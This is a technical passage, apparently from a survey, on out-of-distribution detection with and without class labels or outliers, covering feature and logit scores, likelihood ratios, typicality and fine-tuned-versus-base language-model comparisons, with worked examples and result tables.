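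Another approach keeps the features unchanged and learns a boundary around each intent. If "PIN change" messages cluster tightly and "interest rate" messages are scattered, "PIN change" needs a smaller boundary. Lang and colleagues describe a method that sets these boundaries by balancing the risk of rejecting known messages against the risk of enclosing too much of the space where unknown messages could fall. The method has no outliers to learn from, so its estimate of the second risk is a guess.

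### What the scores assume

All these label-only scores depend on the assumption that whatever separates the known classes will also reveal an unknown one. The classifier's training does not guarantee this.

Li and colleagues argue that detecting outliers from in-distribution labels alone is misconceived, using the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs and then shown a photograph of an aeroplane. If the network separates the two animals mainly by how pointed their ears are, and the same feature responds to the aeroplane's tail fin, it may place the aeroplane among the cats with a very high cat logit. Training did not require the network to learn that cats have fur and aeroplanes do not, because fur does not distinguish cats from dogs.

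Li and colleagues conclude that these scores measure the wrong quantity. They object to logit scores, as they do to OE, because uncertainty about an input's class does not show whether the input came from the training distribution. They add that unusual features do not show this either. They think a better formula cannot fix the problem, because the features may lack the information a detector needs.

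### Testing what the features contain

To measure how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that distinguishes ID features from those of real outliers. They took the features from four ImageNet classifiers and tested the oracle on fresh examples of both kinds. No label-only detector could be trained this way, because the oracle learns from the same kind of outlier it is tested on. The outliers were iNaturalist images, close-up textures, and ImageNet-OOD, a test set of new classes that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky introduced in *ImageNet-OOD*. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder outliers from ID images.

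A nonlinear detector can sometimes avoid errors that a linear oracle makes, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based detector. For example, if ID inputs lie between −1 and 1 on some feature and outliers lie at −3 and 3, a linear score does no better than guessing, while the distance from the centre separates them perfectly. Still, the oracle is a reasonable guide to what the features contain, because it consistently did better than the best of six ordinary scores in their later tests with twelve models.

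A detector may also miss outliers even when the features contain the information needed to detect them. For example, suppose there are 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and outliers differ from ID data only by a shift of 4 in one of them. A Mahalanobis score based on that feature alone has an AUROC above 99%. With all 100 features, random variation in the other 99 obscures much of the shift, and the AUROC drops to about 77%.

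Li and colleagues tested for this by compressing the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, choosing the number that worked best against each set of outliers. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the two vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But a selection that helped with one kind of outlier could hurt with another, so a builder with no outliers cannot tell which directions to keep. In one of the transformers, keeping the 32 directions that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images significantly worse.

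Mahalanobis++ partly addresses this by using ID data alone to remove one misleading property, the length of the feature vector. Some of the error that seems fixable only with outliers may come from a poor description of the ID data.

A smaller experiment shows that detection can fail when a network's features lack the information needed to identify outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features that distinguish cats from trucks do not distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

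### Confident outliers and uncertain normal inputs

Logit scores also have this problem, because the network computes its logits from the features. In addition, detectors that use these scores take uncertainty about the class as evidence of an outlier, so they can flag ambiguous in-distribution inputs and miss outliers that the network classifies confidently.

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of its classes, so it is reasonable for a classifier to have low confidence on them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the logit scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. Conversely, ImageNet classifiers were as confident about striped textures, which match none of their classes, as about ordinary ID images, and a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

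Across fourteen large image models and the same three outlier sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Maximum logit, energy and entropy (how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes) all averaged more than 60%. These poor results cover only logit scores. Müller and Hein's best combination of network and feature score accepted 17.7% of outliers, though it was tested on partly different outlier sets.

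Li and colleagues extended the test to language with BART, a pretrained text model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI. Each Multi-NLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART classified 96.3% of ID examples correctly. The two outlier sets were SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Every logit score had an FPR95 of at least 95% on SNLI. For QNLI, the paper reports inconsistent values, above 92% in the text but 82.6% to 88.4% in the table.

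The SNLI result is weaker evidence against the detector than it seems, because SNLI uses the same three classes as Multi-NLI and a detector of semantic shift should accept its sentence pairs. The FPR95 of 95% means that BART's confidence did not separate SNLI's captions from Multi-NLI text, and arguably a user would not want it to. QNLI is a better test because its task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, is different. The detector failed that test by accepting more than four fifths of the pairs.

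### When all the training data looks alike

The aeroplane example suggests that even far outliers can be hard to detect, and this is especially likely when all the known classes share one setting. For example, information that an image is an X-ray would help a detector reject a holiday photograph, but it doesn't help a classifier identify the disease, because every training image is an X-ray. *Domain Feature Collapse* proves that an idealised classifier, one that compresses its inputs as far as the task allows, keeps no information about the shared setting.

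Real networks do not go quite that far. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained classifiers on eight image collections, each from a single setting, such as satellite images or tissue samples. In six of them, the features varied in only about as many directions as there were classes. Outliers nearly always differed from ID images in other directions, but the differences could be too small for ordinary scores to detect. Standard models could have an FPR95 above 50% even on images from completely different settings.

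They also derived bounds on how well distance and logit scores can separate ID data from outliers when the outliers look like ID data along the class directions and both vary little in other directions. If either condition fails, the bounds provide little information, and these scores may work well.

### Richer features and larger models

One reply to Li and colleagues is that modern classifiers rarely learn from class labels alone. A network pretrained on millions of varied images may already represent fur, metal and wings before it is trained to tell cats from dogs. In Müller and Hein's tests with Mahalanobis++, a ConvNeXt-B trained only on the thousand-class ImageNet had an FPR95 of 44.6%. A version first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K did better, at 24.3%. Lang and colleagues describe a similar advantage in text, where pretrained transformers detected outliers best and older kinds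 of model often did worse than guessing.

Some of the gain may come from the models having seen the outliers during pretraining. Li and colleagues point out that ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, and that models pretrained on ImageNet-21K are much better at detecting them. Such results are weaker evidence of how the models would handle a class that pretraining did not cover.

Rich features do not guarantee reliable detection either. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested DINOv2, a model trained on a large image collection without class labels. Its FPR95 was 1.1% on outliers from other settings but 81.2% on held-out classes from the same setting. They combined training with and without labels by teaching a classifier to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not help separate the known classes. The classifier does not need DINOv2 after training. On outliers from other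 settings, this training cut the FPR95 of a ResNet-50 by 11.6 points with the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points with nearest neighbours, with no loss of classification accuracy.

Detection improves slowly as models get larger. With the largest DINOv2 model that Li and colleagues tested, even the oracle had an error of more than five points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary score did worse. The practical improvement is still large. On the same outliers, that model's FPR95 with maximum logit was 44.8%, against 84.6% for ResNet-18, a small classifier.

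A more accurate classifier does not always detect outliers better. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, then fell slightly. The match between detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of either one alone. For networks with heavily modified training, they recommend distances or other feature statistics over scores that depend on particular patterns of activation. They tuned some detectors on validation data that included outliers, so some of the results do not rely on in-distribution labels alone.

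Li and colleagues found that combining logits and features helped reliably only on textures. If a dog's features match a cat's, the logits computed from those features can't distinguish the two.

### Ensembles and disagreement

Ensemble methods train several classifiers and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input may be an outlier. Suppose one model gives two intents probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if both models had predicted an even split. Ensemble methods can distinguish the two cases by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 when the models disagree and zero when both predict an even split.

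This difference estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited training data. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though the model can still encounter outliers. They fitted a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the range of weights consistent with the training data. As they added ID data, that range narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

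The objection is strongest for a model like theirs, in which enough data determine every weight. Separately trained deep networks can learn different features that fit the ID data equally well. One might separate cats from dogs by their ears and another by their noses, and the two could still disagree about an aeroplane after training on a million more pet images. Finding out whether they disagree reliably would require experiments on full ensembles, because the final-layer test does not measure this.

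### How much detectors lose in practice

The argument shows that label-only detection can fail, but not how badly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) addresses this by comparing a linear oracle with detectors trained without outliers, across images, text and scanned documents. The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on the known classes.

| Known classes | Outliers | Best detector without outliers | Oracle |
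|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | House numbers | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | News articles | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Types of office document | Memos, held out | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Types of office document | CVs, held out | 88.8% | 99.2% |
| Newsgroup topics | Posts on Macintosh hardware, held out | 59.5% | 88.2% |

There was almost nothing left to gain on the house numbers. The gap was between two and ten points in most of the harder tests, but 29 points for the Macintosh posts. These results suggest that Li and colleagues have identified a real limit, though its effect varies greatly. Balachandran retracted an earlier claim that the gap grows steadily as outliers get closer to the ID data, because the measure of closeness was based on how easy the outliers were to detect.

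The oracle in these tests is not a strict upper limit. In one test it scored lower than some competing detectors that used the features themselves, while the oracle used a summary of how the features changed when Balachandran disabled parts of the network. When the oracle and the detectors both used the features for the Macintosh posts, the gap was even larger, with about 91% for the oracle and 57% for the best detector.

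### The value of an imperfect alarm

A detector can be useful even if it doesn't answer the question Li and colleagues think it should. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a monitor should be judged by how well it discards wrong predictions, whatever their cause. For example, a customer whose PIN request goes to the wrong form needs help just as much as one whose request fits no intent.

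By that standard, the much-criticised MSP has an advantage. Averaged over Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, it separated correct from incorrect predictions on ID images with an AUROC of 84.8%. Nearest neighbours scored 63.2%, and GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. GRAM separated outliers equally well from correctly and incorrectly classified images, which makes it a purer OOD detector but no help in catching the classifier's other mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky likewise found that elaborate detectors do about as well as MSP or worse when tests include style changes that don't alter the class.

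Suppose the bank gets 900 normal messages and 100 outliers, and its MSP threshold accepts 95% of the normal ones. With an FPR95 of 60%, the detector flags 40 outliers and 45 normal messages. If the classifier had chosen the wrong intent for 30 of those 45, only 15 of the 85 flags were unnecessary. The detector could be very useful in a system where a flag only passes the conversation to a member of staff.

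However, the 60 missed outliers will tend to be the requests that most resemble a known intent, so a customer who writes "Please freeze my account" may get the wrong form every time.

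## Detecting outliers with neither outliers nor labels

A bank that has only unsorted messages can still build a detector from them. Some systems always lack class labels. A summariser learns from articles paired with summaries, and a translation program learns from sentences paired with translations, so neither has a list of classes. A server writes millions of log lines, and few companies would pay staff to categorise them. If the builder has no outliers either, the detector has to use a method that needs neither labels nor outliers.

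Lang and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied this setting for text, though it is common in computer vision. They also argue that outliers may do more harm in text generation than in classification, because generated text can go wrong in far more ways and an early mistake can cause others in the words that follow.

### Four kinds of score

The most direct approach is to estimate how probable each input is. A language model does this one word at a time, and the likelihood of a message $x$ with $T$ words is the product

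$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model trained on banking messages gives the three words of "Change my PIN" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The likelihood is their product, 0.01, and the negative log-likelihood, used as the OOD score, is 4.6. If the last word were "trousers", with a probability of 0.0001, the score would be 12.2. A language model trained on server logs can flag an unusual line in the same way.

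An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt input is from the original. Suppose normal inputs are pairs in which the second number is twice the first, and the autoencoder keeps a single number. It can rebuild (1, 2) exactly, but it rebuilds (2, 1) as (0.8, 1.6), a squared error of 1.8. It also rebuilds (100, 200) exactly, even if no training pair went above (10, 20), so the error misses this outlier. One remedy is to check whether the compressed number is unusual. Lang and colleagues describe DAGMM, a detector that estimates OOD scores from an autoencoder's compressed representations.

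A one-class boundary encloses the training data without estimating any probabilities. Suppose five messages have feature values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12. The smallest interval that holds all five includes 8, so a new message with that value would be accepted. If the builder lets one example fall outside, the interval shrinks to between 1 and 4, which excludes 8. A one-class support vector machine draws this kind of boundary in many dimensions, and the builder sets roughly what share of the training examples may fall outside it. Lang and colleagues describe a version by Xu and colleagues (2021) that uses the Mahalanobis distance to summarise the features from each layer of a pretrained language model, then draws the boundary around the summaries.

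The last option is to measure distances in features that a network learned by self-supervision, where the training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word. Once such features exist, nearest-neighbour distance needs no labels. Lang and colleagues report that Uppaal and colleagues (2023) detected outliers better with pretrained language models than with fine-tuned ones when the outliers came from a different dataset. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, found that cosine distance, which compares the directions of two feature vectors but not their lengths, outperformed other detectors on large language models. They had fine-tuned the models on ID data, so their result is better evidence for cosine distance than for using features without fine-tuning.

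Self-supervised features perform much worse when the outliers are new classes from the same source, as DINOv2's did in image tests by Yang, Kar and colleagues.

### Rare inputs and likely outliers

All four approaches assume, in one form or another, that an input is probably an outlier if inputs like it are rare in the ID data. Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show what is wrong with this. ID values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and outliers follow N(2, 1). Dividing the outlier density by the ID density gives

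$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}=\frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=e^{2x-2}$$

| Value | ID density | Outlier density | Ratio | Chance of being an outlier, if half of all inputs are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.40 | 7.4 | 88% |

The value −3 is about a twelfth as common as 2 in the ID data, so a density detector gives it a much higher outlier score. But −3 is almost certainly normal, because outliers hardly ever fall there. Across all inputs in the example, ranking by low ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking by the ratio of outlier density to ID density gives 92.1%.

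The density detector is still a reasonable choice, because the ratio above is better only if the builder knows which side the outliers will come from, and a builder with no outliers doesn't know this. If the outliers turn out to follow N(−2, 1), the density detector still gets 85.5%, while a detector that uses the ratio falls to 7.9%.

Li and colleagues use the same example to show that a model that fits the ID data badly can detect outliers better than one that fits it well. Suppose the builder models the ID data as N(μ, 1) and flags values that are improbable under the model. The model fits the data best when μ = 0, but it detects outliers best when μ is far below zero, because larger values are then always less probable, which is the order the ratio would give.

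Density also depends on the scale used to measure the input. If a quantity is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 are equally dense. If someone records its square instead, the point that was 0.1 becomes nine times as dense as the point that was 0.9, though the underlying data are the same. The likelihood ratio stays the same because the change of scale multiplies both of its densities at any given input by the same factor.

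Another problem is that rarity depends on how finely the model divides up the data. Li and colleagues imagine a collection of photographs of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the collection and each cat breed 5%, so a model that tracks breeds treats every dog as a hundred times more unusual than every cat. If the aim is to catch other animals, the model should ignore breeds and learn only how common dogs and cats are, but which differences matter can't be determined from the photographs alone.

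### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Likelihood can also fail on real data, even when nobody would confuse the outliers with the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher probabilities to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, than to CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

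They then fine-tuned the model with outlier exposure, using the margin loss that pushes the probabilities of auxiliary outliers below those of ID images.

| Test outliers | AUROC before exposure | AUROC after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Average of eight sets | 65.8% | 83.7% |

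The fix greatly improves detection, but it turns the model into a detector trained on outliers. Even with the fix, a threshold that caught 95% of the house-number images would wrongly flag 86.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found an even worse case. When they trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST, the handwritten digits, the AUROC was 8.9%. Their explanation was that a picture's likelihood depended heavily on how much of it was black background, with a correlation of 0.85, and pictures of digits have more of it than pictures of clothes.

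Suppose the model gives each background pixel a probability of 0.99, each garment pixel 0.2 and each digit pixel 0.1. A picture with 50 background and 50 garment pixels has a negative log-likelihood of 81, while one with 90 background and 10 digit pixels has 24. The digit looks more normal because it has far fewer non-background pixels, even though the model predicts each of them less well than it predicts a garment pixel.

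Length can have the same effect in text, since each extra word multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. Five words with a probability of 0.1 each have a likelihood of 10⁻⁵. A hundred words with a probability of 0.5 each have a likelihood of only about 10⁻³⁰, even though the model predicts each word much better. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used plain likelihood to separate long newsgroup posts from short film reviews and got an AUROC of 0.8%. Dividing by the number of words, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their language models, removes this particular error.

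Li and colleagues found that more accurate density models can be worse at detecting outliers. They trained several sizes of RealNVP, a model that computes image densities, on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested them with CIFAR-10 images as the outliers. The least accurate versions detected outliers poorly. Detection improved at first as the models became more accurate on faces, but it then levelled off and eventually declined.

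In a second test, they modeled the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian per class. They gradually replaced the covariance estimated from the data with a spherical one, which fits the data less well, and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. This model needs class labels, but it shows the same conflict between fitting the data and detecting outliers. A builder with only ID data can measure how well each model fits but can't use that measurement to choose which one to deploy.

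Reconstruction fails as a detection method in a similar way, because a model that generalises well can rebuild things it has never seen. Li and colleagues gave noisy photographs of textures to a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The model had trained only on ImageNet, yet it often restored the textures accurately. Its training loss worked fairly well as an OOD score on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on textures.

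### Typicality

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out that a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it gives them high densities. They suggest that a detector should test whether an input resembles the model's usual output, rather than whether it has a high density.

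A biased coin shows the difference between density and typicality detectors. If it lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But that sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, because there are vastly more sequences with around ten tails. The negative log-likelihood of 100 heads is 10.5, while that of a sequence with ten tails is 32.5, which is also the average. A density detector rates 100 heads as the most normal result possible, but a typicality detector flags it because its negative log-likelihood is so far below the average.

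The same thing happens to a bell curve in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but in $d$ dimensions nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from it, because there is so little space near the centre. A small colour photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and samples from a bell curve with that many dimensions lie about 55 standard deviations from its densest point.

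Formally, an input is typical if its negative log-likelihood is close to the average for the distribution, known as the entropy $H$:

$$\left|-\log p(x)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

Nalisnick and colleagues estimate $H$ by averaging over the training data. To set $\varepsilon$, they repeatedly draw batches from held-out ID data, measure how much each batch's average differs from $H$, and choose a value that 99% of these differences fall within. The test also works on a single input, but without averaging to reduce chance variation. A chatbot would have to test each message separately because it needs a decision about each one.

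The test succeeded in several cases where likelihood had failed, but its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model.

The typicality test also cannot detect outliers whose likelihoods are typical of the ID data, as Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge. Ten tails followed by ninety heads is a suspicious sequence, but it scores exactly 32.5 and passes. House numbers had a low AUROC because their likelihoods are shifted, and the typicality test can use that shift. For CIFAR-100 the AUROC was 52.4%, so the likelihoods probably overlap too much for either test.

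Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, samples lie about 100 from the centre, and the average of each sample's coordinates is within a few hundredths of zero. A test based on distance would flag the centre as an outlier, but a test based on the average would not. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 would pass the distance test, although its average is 100 standard deviations too high. Using the likelihood settles which quantity to measure, but the result then depends, again, on how the builder recorded the data.

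### Cancelling the background

The Gaussian example suggests a different fix, which is to estimate the likelihood ratio itself. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the best possible score when both distributions are known. Since the builder does not know $p_{\text{out}}$, they have to use another distribution in its place.

Ren and colleagues used a damaged copy of the ID data. They treat each input as a mixture of background, such as black pixels or common words, and meaningful content, such as the shape of a shirt. They train one model on the ID data and a second, identical model on ID data in which they have replaced a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys much of the content but leaves the general statistics, so the second model learns mostly background. The OOD score is

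$$S(x)=\log p_{\text{background}}(x)-\log p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

In the clothing example, suppose both models give background pixels a probability of 0.99, so those pixels cancel out. The ID model gives garment pixels 0.2 and the background model gives them 0.1, so the garment scores −35 in total. Both models give the digit's strokes 0.1, so the digit scores 0 and is now rated more unusual than the garment.

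| ID data | Outliers | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| DNA from known bacteria | DNA from bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The DNA test is the most realistic of the three. The ID data came from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011, and the outliers came from sixty classes discovered after 2016. The share of the letters G and C raised or lowered a sequence's likelihood regardless of whether its class was known, much as the black pixels did for images. The ratio removed most of that effect. Its AUROC of 75.5% beat the 69.5% of an ensemble of twenty classifiers trained with class labels, but would still be a weak basis for a diagnosis.

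Ren and colleagues used outliers from other sources to choose how much damage the method should apply. For the DNA test, these outliers were sixty further classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. Ren and colleagues report that simulated outliers can be used instead, but the published results relied partly on real ones.

Damaged training data alone does not explain the gain. When Ren and colleagues trained a two-way classifier to separate intact pictures of clothing from damaged ones, it detected digits with an AUROC of 45.5%. It had presumably learned to recognise the damage, which digits do not have.

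### A fine-tuned language model and its base

Anyone who has fine-tuned a language model already has two models to compare. Zhang and colleagues let the original, or base, model stand in for the outliers:

$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A bank would fine-tune the model on its unsorted messages. This should raise the probability the model assigns to banking messages and either lower the probability of other text or leave it unchanged. The five messages below have invented likelihoods.

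| Message | Truth | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change my PIN | ID | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 |
| Reissue my lapsed chequebook | ID | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | outlier | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 10 |
| When is my bill due? | outlier | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| Cl1ck 4 fr33 cr3dit | outlier | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.001 |

The fine-tuned model gives the chequebook request a thousandth of the likelihood it gives the question about Peru, because the request's words are rare. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods corrects this, since the base model also gives those words low probability. The ratio doesn't help with the question about the due date, because fine-tuning on banking messages made that question more probable too. It also cancels out the best evidence that the spam is an outlier, which is that its spelling is improbable under both models.

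Jin and colleagues tried this ratio in 2022 with GPT-2, a small model by later standards, and found that it performed worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues got better results with larger models. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first three tests use requests to digital assistants, with unsupported requests or held-out intents as outliers. The others use ordinary email or text messages as ID data and spam as outliers.

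| Test | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Enron email | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| SpamAssassin email | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| SMS text messages | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The ratio was far outperformed on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings in the spam, which the base model represents poorly because it was trained on ordinary language. A larger model with 13 billion parameters did worse still, with an AUROC of 81.0%. Fine-tuning the base model on real spam raised the AUROC to 100%, but that makes the detector outlier-trained.

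They also report near-perfect scores on far outliers, with newsgroup posts as ID data. Some of these results are less impressive than they look, because a detector could do almost as well by measuring length. On short film reviews, plain likelihood has an AUROC of 0.8%, so reversing it gives 99.2%. The ratio can also benefit from length. If fine-tuning made every word of every text 10% more probable, a 300-word post would have a ratio of about 4 × 10⁻¹³ and a 20-word review would have 0.15, even though the model had learned nothing about newsgroups. The longer film reviews in IMDB are a better test, and on those the ratio still scored close to 100%, compared with 75.5% for plain likelihood.

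The ratio did worse on short questions to specialised assistants. Zhang and colleagues used the ratio for MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, to separate maths problems from the general-knowledge questions in BoolQ, and got an AUROC of 13.0%. They then had the model answer each question, since a maths model tends to give absurd answers outside its subject. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated a percentage of states and answered 30. Applying the ratio to the answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to 75.1%. With a legal assistant, the ratio for the answer given the question reached only 13.1% on BoolQ, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 88.8%. Without outliers to test on, a builder would have had trouble choosing between these scores.

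Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, retested the ratio with two Gemma 2 models. Its AUROC was again above 99% on far outliers, but fell to between 73% and 82% when they trained on one of four news topics at a time and treated the other three as outliers. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 86.6% with the smaller model and 84.9% with the larger one.

They compared it with a label-free detector of their own that needs no fine-tuning. Their detector uses sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. For each text, it lists the ten strongest features in every layer. It learns from ID data which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, and unfamiliar transitions raise the OOD score. With the smaller model, the detector reached 88% to 98% on the news topics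 but only 73.9% on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson think its features are too coarse to represent 150 narrowly defined intents.

Missing some of the news articles was hardly an error. When business news was the in-distribution data, the science and technology articles that the detector scored as most normal included one about Intel's higher profits. Without labels, a detector has no information that an editor filed that article under technology.

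### What the background model assumes

Zhang and colleagues observe that plain likelihood is also a ratio, with a background that gives every possible input the same probability. For text, that means assuming that outliers look like random typing. Customers almost never send random typing, which helps explain why likelihood detects misspelled spam well but fluent outliers poorly. Using Ren and colleagues' background model means assuming that outliers share the general statistics of the ID data but lack its content, while using the base language model means assuming that they are ordinary writing on any subject.

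The last assumption seems the most reasonable for a public chatbot, but it makes the detector similar to one trained on real outliers. The ideal two-way classifier also ranks inputs by a ratio of densities, with the collected outliers as the background. So in the ideal case, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base should rank inputs in the same order as a classifier trained to separate banking messages from samples of general text. The comparison doesn't require collecting general text, because the base model has already learned from it.

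The ratio therefore also shares a weakness with outlier exposure. "When is my bill due?" is a tiny part of general text and closely resembles the bank's own messages, so the detector is unlikely to flag it.

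## What in-distribution labels add

Sorting thousands of messages into ten intents takes staff time, so a bank might ask how much the labels would improve its detector. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, isolated the effect of labels by adding them while keeping the images and the network the same. They also proved a bound on how much the labels help. Comparing a label-only detector with a label-free one does not isolate this effect, because the two usually differ in their networks and scores as well.

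### A graph of similar pictures

Du and colleagues represent the ID data as a graph. Each point is an image or an altered copy of one, such as a crop or a blurred version, and each link has a weight that measures similarity. Without labels, the weight depends on how likely one original photograph $\bar x$ is to produce both pictures:

$$w_u(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[T(x\mid \bar x)\,T(x'\mid \bar x)\big]$$

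Here $T(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that altering $\bar x$ gives $x$. Labels add a second term, which links pictures of the same class:

$$w_l(x,x')=\phi_u\,w_u(x,x')+\phi_l\sum_i q_i(x)\,q_i(x')$$

The function $q_i(x)$ is the average probability that a photograph of class $i$ gives $x$, and $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ are chosen weights.

Suppose a collection includes 50 photographs of Ragdoll cats. One crop can come only from the first photograph, with probability 0.1, and another only from the second, with probability 0.2. No photograph produces both, so without labels the two crops have no link. With labels, their values of $q$ are 0.002 and 0.004, and the link has a weight of 0.000008 times $\phi_l$. This weight is tiny, but the labels add such a link between every pair of Ragdoll pictures.

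The network then learns features whose dot products match the link weights as closely as possible, after some rescaling. Du and colleagues show that a form of contrastive training does this by pulling linked pictures together. The training graph contains no outliers, so in their analysis they place each outlier at the point that best reproduces its links to the ID pictures.

Suppose training with labels places all the Ragdolls at (1, 0) and all the Sphynx cats at (0, 1). A Scottish Fold, which is missing from the training data, has a link of 0.3 to each. The point (0.3, 0.3) reproduces those links exactly, and a straight line separates it from both known breeds. Without labels, the known breeds might be spread out along the two axes, anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The Scottish Fold would then lie among them, and no straight line could separate it. A dog with almost no links to either breed would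 land near (0, 0), where a straight line can separate it with or without labels.

This is why the theory expects labels to matter most for near outliers. To make the idea precise, Du and colleagues consider the error of the best straight-line separation between ID and OOD features, or rather an upper limit on that error that is easier to analyse. If $G$ is the amount by which labels reduce it, then

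$$G\ \ge\ \frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\Big[1+\lVert A_{\text{OI}}\rVert^2\big(2N^2-\lVert A\rVert^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert^2$$

$N$ is the number of ID points, $M$ is the number of outliers, and $C$ is a positive constant. $\lVert A_{\text{OI}}\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared links between outliers and ID data, and $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is the same sum for links within the ID data. Both are computed without labels. The last term, $\lVert q\rVert^2$, is the sum of the squares of the $q_i(x)$. Since $2N^2$ always exceeds $\lVert A\rVert^2$, the guaranteed gain grows as the outliers get closer to the ID data. It also grows when the ID pictures are only weakly linked to each other, because the labels can then add more.

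The formula gives a lower bound on the gain from labels, so labels may help with far outliers more than the low bound there guarantees. The proof relies on how fast the error changes when labels first receive a small weight, which makes it less informative about training in which labels dominate. It also assumes that a simple weighted sum of the main features learned without labels can already reveal the classes, so that labels strengthen a distinction the features contain in some form.

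### The gain on real images

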